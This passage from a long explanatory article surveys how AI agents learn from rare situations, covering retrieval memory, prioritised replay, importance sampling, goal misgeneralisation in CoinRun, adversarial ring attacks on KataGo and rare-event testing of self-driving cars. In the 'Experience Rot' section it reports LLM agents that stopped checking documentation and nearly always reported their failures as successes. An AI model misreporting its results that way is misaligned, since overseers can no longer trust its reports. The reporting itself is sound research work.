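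Ferraz, Deffayet and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Augmented LLM Agents*, fine-tuned models on some types of task from ALFWorld, a set of text-based household tasks such as cleaning an apple and putting it in the fridge. They then tested the models on harder types left out of training. For these tests, the memory contained expert runs of the harder types, and the model received the two runs whose task descriptions were most similar to the new task. The table shows the percentage of the harder tasks that each model completed.

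| Model | Retrieval, no fine-tuning | Fine-tuning, no retrieval | Fine-tuning, retrieval added in the test | Fine-tuning with retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3 8B | 47.5 | 34.4 | 67.2 | 88.5 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 4.9 | 1.6 | 3.3 | 73.8 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 70.5 | 21.3 | 70.5 | 90.2 |

The models did best when their fine-tuning included retrieved runs, as one would expect from the codebook and reversal tests. Gemma could hardly use a retrieved run before this fine-tuning. The gains were smaller on ScienceWorld, a set of school science tasks. Ministral reached 42.2% on the harder tasks, and Gemma did not improve.

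The memory has to contain relevant runs, but it does not need many. Without fine-tuning, Ministral completed 65% of the harder household tasks when it could read four runs from a memory covering all types of task, but only 7% when the memory held no runs of the harder types. The fine-tuned Ministral still did well on the household tasks when Ferraz and colleagues cut the memory to five runs of each harder type. Five demonstrations had been almost useless for training a robot, though moving a wine bottle with a real or simulated arm also requires precision that text commands do not.

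Most of these stored runs came from a scripted expert, but agents can also collect their own. In *Self-Generated In-Context Examples Improve LLM Agents for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (2025), agents stored their successful runs and used them as examples, which helped about as much as allowing two or three attempts at each task. An agent has no successful run to store for a task it has never solved, so Ferraz and colleagues tried using failed runs. With neither fine-tuning nor retrieval, Ministral failed all 61 of the harder household tasks in this test. The version fine-tuned with retrieval did substantially better when it could read these failed attempts. On the science tasks, it did worse when it read the first attempts.

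Only one of these 2026 studies made an event rare on purpose and measured how much experience a system needs to handle it. *Learning Situation-Conditioned Thinking Policies for Long-Term LLM Agents* (2026) describes a system that learns from past situations what to consider in a new one, such as the trend, the hazard or its cause. In the rare event, all signals look normal for a long time and then suddenly get worse. The system scored 0.78 out of 1 on such events after 100 past situations, 0.91 after 250 and 0.996 after 500. These totals include situations of all kinds, so the system had learned from far fewer examples of the rare event. It learned a general policy from the past situations instead of looking up individual cases.

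### Lessons or full records

Full records of past runs take up a lot of space, so many systems store short lessons instead. *How Much Should an Agent Remember?* (Jayaram, Isahagian and colleagues, 2026) had agents extract one to three lessons from each run and merged similar ones into guidelines. Putting all 191 guidelines in DeepSeek-V3.2's input raised its completion rate by 9.5 percentage points on AppWorld, a test of using everyday apps. The best number of guidelines depended on the model, and strong models kept improving as the researchers added more. *Memory Tax* (2026) tested a much smaller model and found that several elaborate memory methods did worse on tool-use tasks than retrieving the most similar past runs. On web tasks, lessons could do better than full records.

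Lessons are especially weak on rare cases, because whoever writes one has to guess what will matter later. Yang, Yan and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of this guesswork in *What Is This Memory Useful For?*. They split the records of web agents into 1,889 page visits and had a language model summarise some of them without knowing what questions would follow. In separate calls, the same model then answered questions with and without a given visit in its input. Full records improved its answers more than summaries did, apparently because the summaries had left out details a later question needed. This is the latent-learning problem again, with a summary in place of the network's parameters.

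According to the researchers' automatic check, fewer than 50 of the 1,889 page visits contained the answer to more than one question. A memory that will be useful only once is hard to recognise in advance and also hard to find. Ordinary similarity search put only 40% of the answer-containing visits in its top ten results, although chance would have put about 1% there. An oracle therefore gives an optimistic estimate of what retrieval can do.

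Models can still get many questions wrong when they are given the relevant past runs. In *LongMemEval-V2* (2026), the test these records came from, two models given those runs answered 60% and 65% of questions correctly overall, but only 31% and 48% in a category called "gotchas".

### Forgetting and outdated memories

When its memory fills up, an agent has to delete something. *Selective Memory Retention for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes a system that scores each stored run and deletes those with the lowest scores. Runs score higher if they succeeded, are specific, proved useful in later tasks, and resemble few others. The last criterion protects rare cases, but the usefulness criterion counts against them, because a rare situation may not have come up again yet. Failed runs also score lower, although a failed run may be the agent's only record of a rare situation. Fernandes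 and colleagues' memory selects for rarity itself, so it doesn't penalize rare cases for not yet having been useful.

A small memory can also push an agent in an arbitrary direction. In *When Does Experience Memory Help Closed-Loop LLM Driving Agents?* (2026), a simulated driver given one set of eight stored episodes crashed in every hazardous test episode. When given a different set of eight, it drove so timidly that it ran out of time in all of them. None of the retrieval methods in that study did better than filler text of the same length. An agent that has met a hazard only a few times has to rely on a similarly small set.

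Old memories may also be wrong. In *Experience Rot*, Xu, Yin and colleagues (2026) had six language models use simple calendar, task-list and e-mail services, some of which changed without notice between tasks. In one case, priority 1 changed from most urgent to least urgent. When the documentation did not explain such details, agents with no experience of the service succeeded in 63% of tasks, compared with 100% for agents with up-to-date experience and 23% for those with outdated experience.

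The experienced agents had largely stopped checking the documentation, searching it before acting in at most 6% of runs, and they nearly always reported their failures as successes. Telling them that the service had been updated barely helped. Having them check the result after each action worked, but more than doubled the number of model calls. Xu and colleagues did not vary the time between tasks, but when a situation is rare, the world has more time to change before the agent needs its memory again.

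## Showing agents rare situations more often

An agent that has encountered a hazard only twice has little to learn from, even if its memory is good. Developers can train it on rare events more often, either by repeating the ones it has already experienced or by making them happen more often in a simulator.

### Prioritised replay

Many agents store recent steps in a replay memory and train on them again, usually in random order. *Prioritized Experience Replay* (Schaul, Quan and colleagues, 2015) started from agents that played Atari video games and stored their last million steps. These agents trained on each step about eight times on average, whether it was a rare success or one of thousands of near-identical failures.

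"Prioritized Experience Replay" showed how wasteful it is to replay stored steps at random, using an artificial task much like the corridor of forks, with a reward only at the far end. The agent needed orders of magnitude fewer updates when a program with perfect hindsight picked the most useful stored step each time.

Because no real agent has such a program, Schaul and colleagues used surprise as a substitute. The agent estimates the total reward V that it can expect from each state, and compares this estimate with what happened next:

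δ = reward + γ × V(next state) − V(current state)

Here γ is the discount factor. If the agent expected 0.2 and the episode ends with a reward of 1, δ is 0.8. The probability of replaying step i is then

P(i) = |δ_i|^α / (|δ_1|^α + … + |δ_N|^α)

N is the number of stored steps, and α (unrelated to the Zipfian exponent) sets how strongly surprise affects a step's chance of being replayed. At α = 0, every step is equally likely to be replayed. A small constant added to each |δ| keeps every step's probability above zero.

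Suppose the memory holds 999 failures, each with a surprise of 0.01, and one success with a surprise of 1. Random replay picks the success once in 1,000 draws on average. At α = 0.6, the value the researchers chose for this formula, each failure has a weight of 0.063 and the success has a weight of 1. The program then picks the success about once in 64 draws, nearly 16 times as often as random replay.

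If success depends partly on luck, replaying it 16 times as often will make the agent overestimate its prospects. To correct this bias, the program multiplies each update by

weight = (1 / (N × P(i)))^β

and rescales the weights so that the largest is 1. Before rescaling, the success has a weight of 0.064 at β = 1, which cancels the extra draws. The agent then learns from it in about 16 small steps instead of one large one. At β = 0.4, where training began, the weight is 0.33, so the success has about five times its natural influence. Schaul and colleagues raised β gradually to 1 by the end of training.

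Prioritised replay beat random replay on 41 of 49 Atari games, and *Freshness-Aware Prioritized Experience Replay for LLM/VLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adapts it to language models. But it favours surprising events, which are not always rare. A common event with a random outcome stays surprising however often the agent sees it, and a rare event stops being surprising once the agent learns to predict it. This may be why prioritisation gave no special benefit for rare objects in Chan and colleagues' skewed playroom. Replay also adds no variety, since it only repeats what has already happened.

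### Importance sampling

A simulator can produce new examples of a rare event, each in different circumstances. In *Reinforcement Learning in the Presence of Rare Events*, Frank, Mannor and Precup (2008) considered events that strike whatever the agent does, such as a broken network cable or a gust of wind that rolls a robot over. They raised the event's probability in simulation from its true value p to a higher value q, and corrected for the change with weights:

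weight when the event occurs = p / q

weight when it does not = (1 − p) / (1 − q)

This method is called importance sampling. The correction in prioritised replay uses the same idea, with 1/N in place of p and P(i) in place of q.

Suppose a machine costs 1 to run on an ordinary day, but on one day in 1,000 it breaks down and costs 1,000. The average daily cost is 0.999 × 1 + 0.001 × 1,000, or about 2. A simulation of 1,000 days at the true rate has a 37% chance of containing no breakdowns, which would give an estimate of 1. If the simulation instead uses a breakdown probability of q = 0.1, about 100 of the days contain a breakdown. To correct for the higher rate, each breakdown's cost is multiplied by 0.001/0.1 = 0.01, giving 10, and each ordinary day's cost by 0.999/0.9, giving 1.11. The average is then close to 2.

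| Simulated breakdown rate, q | Weight of a breakdown | Weight of an ordinary day | Standard deviation of one day's weighted cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 (true rate) | 1 | 1 | 31.6 |
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 1.11 | 2.7 |
| 0.5 | 0.002 | 1.998 | 0.001 |
| 0.99 | 0.001 | 99.9 | 9.8 |

At q = 0.99, ordinary days have become the rare event, and the few that occur carry enormous weights. The best rate in this example is close to 0.5, because breakdowns account for half the average cost. Frank and colleagues derive this as a general rule: simulate the rare event in proportion to its contribution to the total. Their method estimates that contribution during learning and adjusts q to match. (Real costs also vary from one breakdown to the next, so some noise would remain even at the best rate.)

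The variance grows exponentially with the length of the episode when the weights of its steps are multiplied together. Suppose an episode has 100 steps, the simulator raises the chance of a breakdown at each step from 0.001 to 0.1, and the program weights each episode by the product of its step weights. About 90% of real episodes contain no breakdown, but only about one in 38,000 simulated episodes contains none, and its weight is 1.11^100, or about 34,000. A typical simulated episode has ten breakdowns and a weight of about 10^−16, so it adds almost nothing to the estimate. The variance of the weight is 0.11 for a single step, about 31,000 for 100 steps and nearly a billion for 200.

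*Understanding the Curse of Horizon in Off-Policy Evaluation via Conditional Importance Sampling* (2019) discusses this problem and a partial remedy. The remedy weights each reward using only the steps that came before it, since later decisions cannot have affected it.

Frank and colleagues tested their method on a simulated telecommunications network linking ten North American cities. Each link failed about once in four years. The method raised the failure rate to about once in 54 days and soon settled on an estimate of the network's value. Ordinary learning reached the same estimate, but much more slowly and with large swings. In a smaller test, where the rare event had a probability of 0.001 per step, the method was more accurate than ordinary learning was with 2,300 times as many simulated steps.

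These experiments measured a fixed policy's performance and did not try to improve it. The method also requires the developer to know the event's true probability and to be able to change it in the simulator.

Full correction leaves the agent's objective unchanged, so the agent still trains for the best average result in a world where breakdowns are rare. If Huang and colleagues are right about small networks, a network too small to hold every skill would still drop the rare one. Leaving out the correction gives the rare skill more weight, but it trains the agent for a world where breakdowns are common, so the agent may learn to be too cautious.

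### Replaying whole levels

Games that generate their own levels allow a simpler approach. *Prioritized Level Replay* (2020) describes a method that estimates how much the agent could still learn from each level and sends it back to the most promising ones. The agent plays the level again with its current policy, so the experience is new even though the level is not. The method significantly improved performance on unseen levels in 10 of the 16 Procgen games. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) gives the sampling rule, which in outline is

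P(level) = (1 − τ) × share based on score + τ × share based on time since last played

The time term brings back levels whose scores may be out of date, and τ sets the term's weight. As with replayed steps, a level can have a high score without being rare.

### Moving the coin in CoinRun

Extra training on rare situations is much more useful if it also prepares the agent for situations it has not seen. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tested agents in an unseen situation using CoinRun, a Procgen game in which the agent dodges enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, its only source of reward. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it elsewhere for the test, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end, still dodging enemies competently. They call this goal misgeneralisation: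 the agent keeps its skills but uses them to pursue the wrong goal.

Scores on such a test can be misleading. In a similar experiment, *CoinRun* (2023), the agent collected 59% of the moved coins, but a simple program that kept running and jumping to the right collected about 55%.

Langosco and colleagues then trained a series of agents with the coin placed at random in some of the levels. Random placement in just 2% of levels greatly reduced goal misgeneralisation, and higher shares reduced it further. A commenter on jbkjr and Langosco's *Empirical Observations of Objective Robustness Failures* (2021), an account of the same project, read the chart as showing that the 2% share cut these failures to about a third. The commenter also noticed that agents died or got stuck more often when more of their training levels had randomly placed coins.

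This is a strong response to a weak incentive. With the coin moved in 2% of training levels, an agent that ignores it and runs to the end would lose only about 1% of its training reward, if it hits about half of the moved coins by accident. But this small share still contains many examples. The agents normally trained on 100,000 levels, so 2% would be some 2,000 levels with the coin in many different places.

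*Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that agents learned to find the coin anywhere in the level after training with it placed anywhere in the last fifth. In a maze game, by contrast, the target's location had to vary more. Langosco and colleagues placed cheese in the upper right corner and gradually widened the area in which it could appear. Performance improved, but the agent kept using location as a guide until the area was quite large.

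### How small a share is enough?

In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) tested three maze games, varying the share of levels that distinguish the true goal from the false one between 0.001% and 10%. With ordinary sampling, the agent needed a share of about 10% in two of the games and about 1% in the third. So the 2% that worked in CoinRun is not a general rule.

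Training with a small share of rare levels can fail because an agent that neglects them loses little average reward. Suppose each level is worth at most 1 point and the true and false goals differ in only a share α of the levels. An agent that pursues the false goal everywhere can then score within α points of the best possible average, so training that stops within that margin may produce such an agent.

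The researchers then tried choosing levels by regret, the gap between the best possible reward on a level and the reward the agent gets. An agent with the wrong goal has little regret on common levels and a lot on rare ones, so the program picks the rare ones more often. In a game where the cheese usually lay in the corner, it was now enough for 1% of levels to have the cheese elsewhere for the agent to learn the right goal, compared with about 10% under ordinary sampling.

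The best possible reward on a level is seldom known, so the researchers substituted the highest reward the agent had ever earned there. In a game about collecting keys to open chests, the agent was unlikely to do well on a rare level by chance, so this substitute underestimated its regret there. One selection method then did worse than ordinary sampling. When a separate program calculated the true best reward, the same method worked at every share tested, down to 0.001%.

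When the training levels included no rare ones, selection could not make the agent see them more often. It could still work if the program also edited levels in ways that created rare ones. With or without editing, the reward has to be correct in the rare levels, which a developer may find hard to guarantee for situations nobody has thought about.

### Go programs and the ring attack

In CoinRun, the same random process placed the moved coins in both training and the test. Go programs have faced a harder test, against opponents that search for situations the training didn't cover.

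KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, learned by playing against itself and is far better than any human. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes a program, trained by reinforcement learning, that beats KataGo but loses to human amateurs. It leads KataGo to build a ring of connected stones, which KataGo wrongly evaluates as safe, and then captures the ring. One of the researchers learned to do this without a computer and beat several top Go programs.

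In December 2022, KataGo's developer set 0.08% of the program's self-play games to start from hand-made ring positions, and later raised the share to a few tenths of a per cent. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, found that the retrained program never lost to the original attacker. They then trained new attackers against it.

They also exposed KataGo to attacks much more often. Over nine rounds, they alternately trained an attacker to beat KataGo and KataGo to beat the attacker, and 18% of KataGo's training games were against the latest attacker. The table shows how often new attacks won. A program plays better when it searches more positions before each move.

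| Defended program | New attack | Positions searched per move | Games won by the attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | Variant of the ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Tricks KataGo into giving away two stones | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Ring with a small group inside | 65,536 | 42% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Long ring, from a separately trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
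| KataGo after nine rounds | The same long ring | 4,096 | 4% |

The May 2024 version had also trained on positions from both attacks that beat the December version. Each defence worked against the attacks it had trained on, and the 4% in the last row shows some protection against a new attack. But no defence stopped every variant, even though people find the variants similar and about equally easy to defend against.

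Tseng and colleagues also tested whether the weakness came from KataGo's convolutional network, which might evaluate a ring from local patterns and miss its overall shape. They trained a vision transformer by self-play until it reached the level of top human players, and a version of the ring attack still beat it in 78% of games. This leaves self-play as a likely cause, because a program that plays only against itself may never explore such positions.

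The share of training games cannot explain why the coin experiment worked and the Go defences did not, since the Go share, 18%, was nine times the CoinRun share. The difference in testing matters more because, unlike in Go, nobody trained an opponent to hide coins where the CoinRun agent would miss them, and such an opponent might have succeeded. The Go task is also harder, because the program has to work out whether a ring will survive, while the CoinRun agent only has to notice a coin.

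### The curse of rarity in driving

Dangerous events are far rarer on the road than moved coins were in CoinRun, and ordinary traffic isn't designed to expose a car's weaknesses. Human drivers have a fatal crash about once every 100 million miles. Liu and Feng (2022), in *"Curse of Rarity" for Autonomous Vehicles*, argue that this rarity leaves a car with few useful examples and makes them hard to pick out from the noise.

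Suppose a share ρ of the training data is safety-critical, and the gradients from all other driving average out to zero. They still vary from sample to sample, and that variation adds noise. If critical and ordinary gradients are about the same size, then

variance using all the data ≥ (1/ρ) × variance with ordinary driving counted as zero

When one sample in a million is critical, ignoring the rest would reduce the variance by a factor of at least a million. Liu and Feng expect the equal-size assumption to hold mainly early in training. Later, a network that drives well on ordinary roads should get small gradients from them, so keeping those samples probably adds much less variance. *Towards provable probabilistic safety for scalable embodied AI systems* (2025) restates the argument more strongly, claiming that the variance grows exponentially with rarity. But in the 2022 theorem, making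 an event ten times rarer raises the minimum variance tenfold.

Training a self-driving car only on critical moments requires a way to recognise them. Selecting only crashes would leave out near misses in which the car did the right thing, and it has to learn from those too. A recording of a crash may also begin with minutes of uneventful driving. *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (2018) gives every simulated drive a continuous safety score, instead of only labelling it as a crash or not, and estimates how often the score falls below a threshold.

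The variance of importance sampling can grow exponentially with the number of random choices, and each additional vehicle adds more of them. Liu and Feng report that most tests based on importance sampling had therefore covered only short scenes with few vehicles.

In *Dense Reinforcement Learning for Safety Validation of Autonomous Vehicles* (2023), Feng, Liu and colleagues trained the surrounding cars to make dangerous moves at critical moments, and left uneventful moments out of that training. They then weighted the test results to reflect how often such moves occur naturally, which let them measure a car's safety 1,000 to 100,000 times faster than in ordinary simulated driving. This faster testing does not show that training a car in such traffic makes it safer.

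Developers now train on enriched data. CBINEWS's *解析长尾挑战* (2026) describes two programs at Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance and self-driving systems. The first searches millions of hours of recordings for recurring failures, such as missing a low object that blends into the road. It proposes a cause, finds similar scenes to test that explanation, and adds the most useful scenes to the training data. The second rebuilds a failure as a realistic simulation and varies the weather, the light, and the object's size, shape and position. Mobileye leaves out events so odd that they may never recur.

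Like KataGo's hand-made rings, these variants start from a failure the developer already knows about. A convincing test would keep some kinds of hazard out of the simulator, then check whether training on the others helped the car handle the missing ones. Another approach is to give the car more feedback in ordinary driving. *A Risk-Field Enhanced Closed-Loop Digital Twin Framework for Autonomous Driving Safety Validation* (2026) proposes a continuous measure of the risk around the car, so the car can learn that it was in danger without crashing.

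The largest body of real-world evidence comes from Waymo, whose cars had driven more than 200 million miles without a human driver by August 2026, according to its *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026). Carscoops' *Waymo Says Its Cars Are Involved In 95% Fewer Serious Crashes* (2026) reports the company's comparison with human drivers. Even 200 million miles is too few to measure the rate of fatal crashes well, because human drivers would average only about two over that distance and would have a 14% chance of having none.

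A system can have a good average record and still have trouble in rare situations. The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) reports that Waymo's cars kept meeting new and unexpected situations as the service spread to 15 US cities. *The 5 Most Concerning Incidents Involving Waymo Vehicles* (Hawkins, 2026) adds that some problems remained after a software fix. A software fix need not involve any new training, so these problems are weak evidence about how well training on rare scenes generalises, even if they resemble KataGo's repeated losses to new rings.
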